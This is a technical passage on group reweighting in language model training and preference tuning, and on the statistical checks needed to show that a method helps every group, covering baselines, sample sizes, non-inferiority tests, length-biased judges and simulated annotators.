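
| Small language's share | Small language's loss | Large language's loss |
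|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.78 | 1.70 |
| 20% | 2.53 | 1.75 |
| 30% | 2.47 | 1.80 |
| 40% | 2.47 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 2.51 | 1.94 |
| 70% | 2.67 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.88 | 2.70 |

The small language does best when its share of the weight is about 34%. Raising its share towards that point helps it but hurts the other language, and raising it further hurts both. Reweighting can therefore help both languages only by lowering a share that is above 34%. Plain pooling would give the small language a share of 2.5%, so a developer who starts from pooled data faces a trade-off all the way up to 34%.

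The turning point rises with the amount of data, from about 25% for 100,000 examples to 58% for a million, according to the same formula. The choice of languages hardly matters, since Chen and colleagues fit the formula to French, German and Chinese by changing only the constant.

They also fitted the two exponents for larger models. The exponent of the overfitting term rose from 1.21 at 64 million parameters to 3.43 at 317 million, and they conclude that larger models overfit small languages more. The formula doesn't clearly support this, because $1.18p$ is less than 1 for any share below 85%, so a higher exponent makes the term smaller. With the exponents for the largest model, the turning point for 260,000 examples moves up to about 52%. That model also trained on up to 16 times as many tokens, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

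The formula holds for one model and one training length, so its percentages don't carry over to preference tuning, though the shape of the curve probably does. With 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority comparisons, 10,000 draws with equal weight on each group show the model each minority comparison 2.5 times on average. Reward models sometimes overfit on a second pass, so a minority this small could already be past its turning point.

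### Romanian and French

Xin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired French with Romanian, which had far less data. The training losses formed a clear front along which one language could improve only if the other got worse. On test data the front disappeared, and models trained on about 30% Romanian and 70% French were best for both languages. MGDA, PCGrad and the other specialised optimisers settled near equal weights and did significantly worse on test data.

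Xin and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, with a smaller share of the batch for Romanian limiting overfitting. That explains Romanian's results, but not why French did no better with 80% or 90% of the batch.

The runs covered Romanian shares from 10% to 90%, whereas plain pooling would give Romanian about 1.5%. At 30%, each Romanian sentence still counts about 29 times as much as a French one. The experiment therefore shows that equal weights were too high for Romanian, but not that raising its share from 1.5% to 30% helps French.

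Distillation can help small languages without relying only on their share of the training data. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Higher Pareto Frontier in Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained two models side by side, one on the natural proportions and one with more weight on small languages. In one version, each model also learned to copy the other's predictions, but only for languages on which the other had the lower validation loss. On translation from six languages into English, this raised the average score of the model that favoured small languages from 19.9 to 21.7 BLEU, compared with 20.6 for ordinary training on the natural proportions. These scores are averages, so an individual language could still have scored lower.

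### Why weights fade in models that fit everything

Overfitting also has an opposite effect, in which the group weights stop mattering at all. Take a classifier trained with the logistic loss, and let $m$ be the margin by which it gets a training example right. For a large margin, an example with weight $w$ contributes

$$w \log(1 + e^{-m}) \approx w e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

Multiplying an example's weight by 4 has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If typical margins are around 2, that is a big change. But a model that can classify every training example correctly can always lower its loss further by increasing all the margins. Once they reach 50, a shift of 1.39 hardly changes what the model learns.

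Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine starting points, which removes some noise.

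The effect of the importance weights also faded when they tuned BERT, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect because it stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not restore it. A student replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), confirmed most of this, but found that the L2 penalty restored the effect only when the classes had equal amounts of training data.

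Weights can also lose their effect on the final model when the loss has a definite minimum. Suppose a linear model with more parameters than examples minimises squared error by gradient descent. Each step moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the examples exactly, so training ends there with any positive weights. *Contextures* (2025) extends this argument to weights that change during training, including those of robust reweighting, and concludes that they cannot improve on plain training in such models because the two methods produce models that are too similar.

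The conclusion depends on having a large enough model and training it long enough without much regularisation. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains that early stopping and strong penalties both keep the parameters from growing without limit, and the weights then have a significant effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones, and that in some settings it speeds up training without changing the final model.

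### Robust reweighting with and without regularisation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied what fading does to robust reweighting, using much the same weight updates as Group Robust Preference Optimization. Each of their three datasets contains a misleading shortcut:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 pictures of birds, mostly on a matching background. The smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.
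- CelebA, here labelled by hair colour, has 162,770 faces. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Words such as "never" often go with contradiction. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs that contain such a word although the first sentence implies the second.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for plain training and robust reweighting.

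| Data and training | Plain, average | Plain, worst group | Robust, average | Robust, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
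| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, plain training and robust reweighting both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Reweighting therefore had almost nothing to correct, and it made little or no difference to the worst group on CelebA and MultiNLI. With strong regularisation, the models could no longer fit every example. Plain training then kept average accuracy high at the expense of the small groups, which robust reweighting protected. On BERT, stopping after 3 passes instead of 20 helped the worst group, but L2 penalties of various strengths didn't.

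Sagawa and colleagues tabulate results only for the average and the worst group. In four of the five regularised comparisons, the worst group improved but the average fell, so another group must have got worse.

The exception is Waterbirds with a strong penalty, where the average rose by 0.9 points. The smallest group makes up 1.2% of that average, so if it was the worst group, its improvement accounts for roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points of the rise, and the other groups gained slightly overall. This may be a Pareto gain over plain training with the same penalty. But the average is 0.7 points lower than with plain training at standard settings, so at least one group lost relative to that baseline. The closest result to a Pareto gain over a good baseline is Waterbirds at standard settings, where the worst group gained 17 points and the average barely changed.

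A more thorough search over settings gave trade-offs on all three datasets. Robust reweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Static weighting with equal weights came close to these results on the image datasets. On MultiNLI, it lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2% and worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because the rarest group had too much weight and the model concentrated on it at the expense of the others.

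Regularisation narrows the generalisation gaps but doesn't make them equal. In the robust Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each group's gap to its loss and minimised

$$\max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right),$$

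where $n_g$ is the number of examples from group $g$ and the developer chooses $C$. With $C = 2$, the correction is 0.045 for a minority with 2,000 comparisons and 0.022 for a majority with 8,000. Training then treats the two groups as equally well served only when the minority's training loss is 0.022 lower. On Waterbirds, the correction raised the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

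*Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) fits the model with a weighted loss and separately searches for the group weights that give the lowest worst-group loss. There are far fewer group weights than model parameters, so the weights are less likely to overfit.

Recent results on regularisation are mostly consistent with this. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied a form of robust reweighting to Llama-3.2-3B in a labelling task. A stronger L2 penalty lowered the validation loss of every group at the level of individual label codes, by between 0.016 and 0.068. Both runs used robust reweighting, so this Pareto gain came from the penalty.

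One reproduction fits less well with the theory that the effect of weights fades during long training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied robust reweighting to models that had already learned a shortcut from about 800 examples. Training often took several hundred passes to settle, and sometimes over a thousand, but reweighting still raised the average of the group accuracies on most datasets. In one case, the model went from misclassifying nearly the whole minority group to classifying about half of it correctly. Weights can evidently still matter after long training, although this average doesn't show whether accuracy fell for the best-served group.

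### What this implies for DPO

No one appears to have tested directly whether group weights lose their effect in DPO, but its loss has the same logistic form. In most preference datasets, one person judges each pair, so no pair has conflicting labels, and a large enough model could rank every training pair as labelled, including the mislabelled ones. The margins between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers could then keep growing, and the group weights would gradually lose their effect.

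Low-rank adapters are unlikely to prevent this. A rank-64 adapter on a single large weight matrix has more than twice as many trainable parameters as Community Alignment has comparisons. IPO's fixed targets stop the margins from growing, but if the model can reach every target exactly, training with any positive weights still leads to zero loss.

Weights keep their effect when people from different groups judge the same pair and disagree, because a shared model can't satisfy all of them however long it trains. They also keep their effect when training stops after one or two passes, as it usually does, because the margins stay small. Most preference tuning is therefore closer to Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopping runs, which mostly produced trade-offs, than to their fully trained ones.

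The number of passes over the training data also affects the weights in robust reweighting. In the first pass, the loss on each comparison comes from a model that hasn't trained on it yet, so it resembles a held-out loss. In later passes, a small group whose comparisons the model has memorised has a low training loss and so gets less weight, even if the model does badly on new comparisons from that group. Computing the weights from held-out comparisons would avoid this, but a small group has few to spare.

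### New comparisons or the same ones again

Collecting another comparison is better than doubling the weight of an existing one. Suppose a developer has 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority comparisons and wants both groups to count equally. The weighted loss estimates the loss on all possible comparisons, and the minority's half of that estimate comes from only 2,000 examples. If individual losses vary equally within both groups, the estimate is as noisy as one from 6,400 comparisons split evenly, which is 3,600 fewer than the developer collected.

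Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, prove a general version of this result and propose a formula for how a group's loss depends on the data:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $n$ is the number from all groups. The first term is the part of the loss that only the group's own examples can reduce, the second is the part that examples from any group can reduce, and the third is the part that no amount of data removes.

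Reweighting changes neither the number of comparisons from each group, $n_g$, nor the total, $n$, but collecting new data raises both. For example, 2,000 new minority comparisons might raise the minority's $n_g$ from 2,000 to 4,000 and $n$ from 10,000 to 12,000. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5, the minority's first term then falls by 29%, and the second term falls by 9% for both groups. New data from one group can be a Pareto gain, but only if $\tau_g$ is above zero for the other group, so that it also benefits from the new data.

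Rolf and colleagues found that datasets differ greatly in how much a group benefits from other groups' data. In a dataset of animals and vehicles, a group's performance depended almost entirely on its own examples. In predictions of book ratings from reviews, both groups benefited from the total number of examples. In skin images, data from older patients improved performance on younger patients, but not the other way round.

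If the budget is fixed, more data from one group means less from another. The formula gives the split that minimises the average loss over the whole population. If the groups differ only in size and $p = 1$, each group's share of the data should be proportional to the square root of its share of the population. For a population split 80/20, the best split of the data is 67/33. This overrepresents the minority, although the majority would do better with more of its own data.

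In experiments on five datasets, Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the data while keeping the total size fixed. Static and robust reweighting helped most when one group's share was very small, and the benefit shrank as the shares approached the best split. Reweighting never fully made up for a badly composed dataset. On two datasets static reweighting had little effect, and on the book reviews it increased the loss.

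They also tested whether a small pilot sample can be used to decide what data to collect. They fitted the formula to 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy, then used it to choose the split for a new, larger training set. On average over ten trials, the chosen splits gave a lower worst-group loss than equal or population shares, with no rise in the average loss. But the recommended split was unreliable. For a new set of 40,000 reviews, one group's recommended share ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on the pilot sample.

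More data doesn't help every small group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that a subgroup's share of the training data is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others. It also found that the degree of separation between subgroups in the model's internal representation predicts whether their share matters.

### Sharing what the groups have in common

Each reward model in MaxMin-RLHF learns only from its own group's comparisons, so the second term in the formula of Rolf and colleagues vanishes and only the group's own sample size, $n_g$, matters. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues with smaller minorities. The minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank, and the minority needed about 20% of the data to score nearly as well as the majority.

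SharedRep-RLHF, an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, uses one reward model with a shared layer and a small output for each group. Comparisons from all groups train the shared layer, and each group's own comparisons determine how its output combines that layer's features. The language model then trains on the worst-off group's reward, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

The paper supports this with an error bound that shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, while the bound for separate reward models depends on the group's own number. For a 1% minority, the first bound would be about ten times tighter. The claim is too strong as stated, because it would also cover a group with no comparisons, and no data would then determine how that group combines the features.

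Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method with simulated preferences. In the film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, and the minority wanted positive sentiment (70% of its score) and brevity (30%). In mathematics problems from GSM8K, correctness made up 20% of each group's score. The rest depended on brevity for the majority and on detailed, step-by-step explanations for the minority. In each cell, the first number is for MaxMin-RLHF and the second is for SharedRep-RLHF.

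| Task and minority share | Minority score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.445 / 0.693 |
| Film reviews, 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 0.567 / 0.670 |
| Film reviews, 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.592 / 0.767 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.523 / 0.750 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.239 / 0.310 | 0.405 / 0.598 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 0.194 / 0.293 | 0.574 / 0.587 |
| Mathematics, 15% | 0.317 / 0.277 | 0.538 / 0.530 |
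| Mathematics, 20% | 0.296 / 0.270 | 0.522 / 0.599 |

On the film reviews, the shared layer improved both groups' scores over MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share. This makes sense because both groups like short texts, and the minority's reward model can learn this preference from the majority's comparisons. In mathematics, both groups gained when the minority had 1% or 10% of the data. Both lost at 15%, and only the majority gained at 20%. The minority's own reward model was apparently good enough with 15% of the data, so the 20% threshold isn't a general rule.

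Mukherjee and colleagues also counted how often each model's answers beat those of a model trained on the true preferences, and these results were less favourable to the majority. On the film reviews, the majority's win rate was lower with the shared layer at minority shares of 1%, 5% and 10%. At the 5% share, it fell from 34% to 15%. In a third task, based on Anthropic's HH dataset, with a 1% minority that cared only about helpfulness, the minority's score rose from −0.038 to 0.017 while the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329.

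The mathematics results also vary in ways that the minority's share of the data can't explain. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority scored 0.239 when it made up 1% of the data but only 0.137 when it made up 5%. The paper gives errors of at most 0.004 for these scores, so chance differences between training runs may be much larger than those errors.

The comparisons show that a shared layer can help a minority group with too little data for its own reward model. But none of them includes a single reward model trained on the pooled data, so they don't establish that both groups end up better off than with ordinary RLHF.

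## How to tell a real gain for all from an apparent one

SharedRep-RLHF does not include a comparison with ordinary RLHF, and this kind of gap is common. Robust reweighting can appear to help every group even when it achieved nothing, because the baseline may be weak, the test too small, the measure misleading or the groups badly chosen.

### Weak baselines

The learning rate is the first thing to check. Xin and colleagues simulated nine tuning studies, each trying only three learning rates, ten-fold apart. The first used 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the second used 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2, and so on. Each study kept its best model. The standard deviation across these nine models was 6 to 7 times that from retraining the best setting with different random seeds.

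Suppose accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If two equally good methods are each tuned on their own coarse grid, the difference between their best results then has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. A one-point gain would be far larger than the seed noise but about the same size as the tuning noise. Repeating both runs with five seeds, as Ramesh and colleagues did, does not remove the tuning noise.

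A fairer test gives both methods the same number of runs. For example, a developer could train 30 models with static weights (five weightings at each of six learning rates) and 30 with robust reweighting (five values of the step size $\eta$ at the same six rates). Plain pooling should be one of the five static weightings. If another static weighting does as well as robust reweighting for every group, the gain over plain pooling may be real, but it did not require changing the weights during training.

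With 30 static models and noisy scores, one may also beat the robust model by luck, so the developer should choose models on validation data and compare the chosen ones on separate test data. In the CelebA test by Xin and colleagues, static weighting had an average error of 8.73% on validation data and 9.23% on test data. This half-point gap is about four times the difference between static weighting and PCGrad on the test data. Kurin and colleagues note that several earlier papers on multi-task optimisers reported only validation results.

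Regularisation also needs to be tuned separately for each method. On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues found that PCGrad and the plain sum of losses both did best with an L2 penalty ten times as strong as MGDA's best, so using one penalty for all methods would have favoured some of them.

For methods that slow training, an equal budget can also mean equal computing time. MGDA needs extra time to compute separate gradients, and Xin and colleagues used that time to train a deeper network with static weights instead. The deeper network had four times as many layers but trained slightly faster than the small one with MGDA, and its whole Pareto front was better.

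Robust reweighting can also speed up learning by making each parameter update larger. To check this, a developer can record the size of the updates after Adam has rescaled them. If the robust run's updates are 20% larger, the developer should rerun the baseline with a learning rate about 20% higher. In RLHF, the developer should also compare the two models' rewards at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

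If the baseline's held-out losses were still falling when training stopped, both methods also need longer runs on new comparisons.

### Too few comparisons

Chakraborty and colleagues used 50 prompts. If each prompt gives one independent comparison, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/50}$, or about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 10 points.

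The six gains of max-min training over the 1:1 baseline average 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 4 if they are independent. If there were no real difference, all six would favour max-min training with probability 1/64. But both groups in a pair judged the same two models on the same prompts, so the evidence may be closer to three independent results, which would all favour max-min training with probability 1/8. The results are compatible with either a gain for every group or no gain.

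The number of usable comparisons may be even smaller. Win rates such as 57.78% are impossible with 50 equally counted comparisons, but 26 wins out of 45 would give that figure. Perhaps ties or unusable verdicts were excluded.

Comparisons that share an annotator or a prompt also carry less information than independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

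Community Alignment has about 73 comparisons per annotator. If any two results from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of an average over the whole dataset is $1 + 72 \times 0.05 = 4.6$ times as large as the simple formula gives, and the standard error is about twice as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

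These standard errors reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test comparisons. They can show that one trained model is better than another, but showing that the method will produce a better model when training is repeated requires several training runs of each method.

### Showing that no group lost

Researchers often claim that no group lost because they found no statistically significant loss, but a small test usually misses even a large loss. With 50 independent comparisons per model, a true loss of 10 points would be statistically significant only about 17% of the time.

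*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports a large difference that was not statistically significant. Models from various countries averaged 77.3% accuracy when tested in their home language and 65.0% in other languages. With only 10 results in the first set and 50 in the second, the p-value was 0.108. The paper cautions against reading much into the result.

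A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Let $d_g$ be the new model's accuracy for group $g$ minus the baseline's, and let $\Delta$ be the largest loss that the developer considers unimportant. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets it out, the test starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by at least $\Delta$. At the one-sided 5% level, the developer may reject that assumption only if

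$$\hat d_g - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat d_g) > -\Delta.$$

If the estimated loss is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6, the lower bound on the change in score is −1.5, which is within the 2-point margin, so the group passes. With a standard error of 1.5, the bound is −3.0 and the group fails on the same estimate, so too little data now counts against the claim.

The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on 542 programming tasks, or about 16 tasks. This was less than the smallest improvement from switching to a larger model, 5.2 points, and the verdicts were the same for any margin between 2.6 and 3.1 points. A suitable margin may also depend on how predictable a group is. If the best possible accuracy is 90% for one group and 70% for another, a 2-point loss is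 a twentieth of the possible improvement over guessing for the first group and a tenth for the second.

The required number of comparisons grows quickly as the margin shrinks. Suppose the two models are equally good, accuracy is near 50%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing. With separate test comparisons for each model, the number per model and group is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{\Delta^2}.$$

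For a 2-point margin, the required number is about 7,700. It falls to about 3,400 if the new model is truly one point better, and rises to about 31,000 if it is one point worse, which the margin still allows.

A change counts as a gain for all only if every group passes its own test. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses such a rule, with a margin of 0.02, to compare error detectors. The rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because if one group truly lost more than the margin, that group would pass at most 5% of the time, so all groups would pass no more often than that. However, requiring every group to pass lowers the chance of success. If five groups each have an independent 80% chance of passing, all five pass only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 14,100 comparisons per model and group.

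Passing these tests shows only that no group lost more than the margin. A Pareto gain also requires that at least one group clearly improved. If the developer names that group in advance, an ordinary test is enough, but looking for an improvement in any of the groups requires a correction for multiple tests.

### What pairing saves

Testing both models on the same comparisons reduces these numbers considerably. Many comparisons are easy or hard for both models, and this shared variation cancels when the developer takes the difference on each comparison before averaging. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula in the same paper gives one half. Using one half lowers the example's recommended test size from 969 questions to about 727.

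How precisely a difference in accuracy can be measured depends on how often the two models rank a pair differently, because one is right and the other wrong only on those pairs. If they disagree on a share $q$ of $n$ comparisons, the variance of the difference in accuracy is about $q/n$. The table shows how many comparisons each group needs to rule out a 2-point loss when the models are equally accurate.

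| Test | 80% chance that one group passes | 80% chance that all five groups pass |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comparisons | 7,700 per model | 14,100 per model |
| Same comparisons, models disagree on 30% | 4,600 | 8,400 |
| Same comparisons, models disagree on 20% | 3,100 | 5,600 |
| Same comparisons, models disagree on 10% | 1,500 | 2,800 |

If the robust model and the baseline disagree on 20% of cases, comparing them on the same human judgements requires 3,100 judgements per group instead of 15,400. The reduction is likely to be large when both models start from the same reference model and are trained on mostly the same data.

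Even so, many studies have fewer test questions than this. In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, about 31 test questions came from China. If their two models disagreed on 20% of those questions, the test could rule out, with 80% power, only losses of about 20 points or more.

Win rates need a different design, because each model writes its own answers. If people compare the new model's answers directly with the baseline's, about 3,900 independent judgements per group are enough to rule out a win rate below 48%. Direct comparison also avoids the extra noise from comparing each model with a third one.

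With enough data, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models showed statistically significant differences between the languages, but all four differences were below 5 points, within the chosen margin of 10. A statistically significant loss for one group may likewise be too small to matter if it falls within a margin the developer fixed beforehand.

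### Judges that reward length

Win rates often come from a language model acting as judge, and many such judges favour longer answers. If robust reweighting makes answers longer, the new model can appear to help every group, including one that prefers short answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured how answer length relates to rank on medical questions by comparing answers to the same question ranked by the same judge. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on single questions and 3 places better in six-turn conversations. If the relation holds for smaller changes, an answer 30% longer would rank about half a place better on single questions. Some of this difference may reflect real quality, since longer answers can be more complete.

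To separate length bias from a preference for completeness, *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers in which the longer one was more complete, and on pairs in which it added elaboration but no new facts. All five could recognise the more complete answer. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer when the extra text was padding, so length bias depends on the judge.

People, like model judges, may favour longer responses. In the spoken dialogues of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), the preference for longer responses was 12.9% among human judges and 17.3% among model judges. A judge's preference for length is therefore an error only to the extent that it differs from the group's.

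*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a judge's bias toward longer answers as its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. A developer can compute this difference for each group. If it is 5 points for the majority and 30 for the minority, longer answers will inflate the minority's apparent gain much more than the majority's. Comparing win rates only on pairs of similar length is a useful second check.

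Judges can also favour models related to them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined judges that scored models trained on synthetic data. The average bias was 19.3% when the data came from a descendant of the judge and the test repeated the training instructions. It was 8.9% for data from the same series of models and 2.8% for a different series in the same family. A judge should therefore not be used to compare a robust model trained on its own preferences with a baseline trained on human preferences.

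### Language models in place of groups

A developer who can't recruit enough people from every group may ask a language model to judge responses as if it were a member of each one. In the larger experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, so the win rates measure how well each model matched GPT-4's simulation of the groups' preferences.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such simulations match real people by asking 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. On a scale where 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability and 100 means a perfect match, the best model scored 40.8. The models did worst with religious and ideological groups. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions where people differ, which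 are the most likely to involve a trade-off.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on four questions from the World Values Survey. They divided respondents into more than 600 small groups by country, age, sex and other traits. The median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, which sounds good. But giving every group the same average answer did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests. The median score for reproducing which groups resemble each other and which differ was only 0.06.

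Most of the models also made the groups too similar. If simulated groups have nearly the same taste, whatever pleases one will please the others, so a real trade-off can look like a gain for all. Fine-tuning on Mexican survey data moved the models' average answer closer to the Mexican average, but did not improve how well they represented differences among Mexicans.

A real gain for two groups can also look like a trade-off if the model exaggerates the differences between them, as with the simulated American political camps. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) cites evidence that describing a group in the prompt can trigger the model's stereotypes of it, which may cause this exaggeration.

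Agreement among several model judges is weak evidence that they are right. In a small test in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), model judges playing particular users agreed with people 89.5% of the time on ordinary prompts. On prompts rewritten to suit each user, the model judges always agreed with one another, but people agreed with them only 50% of the time and with other people 40%. Those prompts were selected partly for high consensus, which makes the perfect agreement less surprising.

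The best check is a sample of human judgements from every group on both models' answers. The developer should use it to check whether the simulated judge measures the difference between the models correctly, as well as how often it agrees with people. If the simulated judge matches a group's choices 80% of the time and its errors are random, a true 2-point fall in that group's win rate appears as a fall of only 1.2 points, because wrong verdicts cancel some of the right ones. Detecting the fall then takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would with a judge that made no errors.

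### Reward models as judges and changes in confidence

A reward model's scores are an unreliable measure of a language model trained on them, because training favors answers that score highly, including answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between response length and the scores of several reward models. If two groups' reward models share this bias, longer answers raise both groups' scores even if neither group likes them better.

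The minority's apparent gain is the least reliable, because its reward model was usually trained on the fewest comparisons. A better test is to score the answers with a second set of reward models, each fitted to comparisons from its group that were not used in training. The two sets may share biases, so a sample of human judgements is still necessary.

Held-out DPO loss avoids the problem of judges, but it can fall without any improvement in how the model ranks answers. Suppose an overconfident baseline always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95, and its ranking is right 80% of the time for the majority and 70% for the minority. Another model that ranks every pair the same way but always predicts 0.80 would have a lower loss for both groups.

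| | Majority loss | Minority loss | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, predicts 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.935 | 80% | 70% |
| New model, predicts 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.639 | 80% | 70% |

Measured by loss, this is a large Pareto gain, but the new model has learned nothing more about either group. The developer can check this by multiplying all of the baseline's score gaps by a constant, chosen to minimize pooled loss on validation data. Here a constant of about 0.47 turns a predicted probability of 0.95 into 0.80, and most constants near it remove nearly all of the difference in loss. The developer should also fit a separate constant for the new model. Any gain that remains after both adjustments comes from better rankings or better estimates of which pairs are uncertain.

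Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found a similar effect when they compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with an original prompt. Thirty-one of them significantly changed accuracy on whichever of the two classes the model handled worse, but none significantly improved average accuracy over both classes. The prompts mostly made the model stricter or more lenient.

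### Harm inside a group

A group's average can rise while some of its members lose. If 80% of a group gains 3 points and the other 20% loses 6, the average still rises by 1.2 points. We can infer less about any one member from the average when the group is larger and more varied.

Combinations of traits can matter even when no single trait seems to. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with annotators of offensive content, grouping the annotators by region, age and sex together. On most of its datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. A breakdown by region alone would not show which men or women were affected.

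Finer groups quickly become too small to test. Dividing five countries by two sexes and three age bands gives 30 groups. If each group has an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, all 30 pass about once in 800 attempts. If the models disagree on 20% of comparisons, raising the chance that all 30 pass to 80% requires about 8,300 comparisons per group, or 250,000 in total.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) gives a way to search for harm without naming every subgroup. The method trains a second model to predict loss from known traits, then estimates the average loss, with a confidence interval, among the people with the highest predicted loss, such as the top 10%. The second model predicts only on data it did not train on, which limits overfitting. A developer could apply this method to the change in loss from the baseline to the robust model. If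 average loss rises by less than the margin even among the 10% with the worst predicted change, large hidden harms linked to those traits are unlikely.

### A worst group chosen on the test set

Choosing the worst group by its baseline test score creates another false gain. Suppose a baseline serves five groups equally well, but each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 points. By chance, the lowest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points below the true value on average, and the highest about 3.5 points above it. If a new model is equally good and its errors are independent, the "worst" group will appear to gain about 3.5 points on average and the "best" group to lose about 3.5, which could be mistaken for an effect of robust reweighting.

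Clinical researchers call the same problem the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that when researchers pick a subgroup because its result is extreme, the estimate is biased and the ordinary confidence interval is too narrow. Choosing the worst group on validation data and measuring its gain on new test data fixes this. Testing both models on the same comparisons also helps, because much of the error cancels. In the paired tests by Marchenko and Somov, choosing the worst group on the test set inflated the significant gains by less than 5%.

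Choosing the best of many models had a much larger effect. On comments about eight identity groups, the best of the 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. Marchenko and Somov estimated how much the best of 36 would gain by luck. They repeatedly resampled the test examples, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that none was truly better than the original, and recorded the largest remaining gain. This averaged 2.7 points, so the reported gain was smaller than the average gain from luck alone. A developer who tries 30 settings of robust reweighting can use the same calculation.

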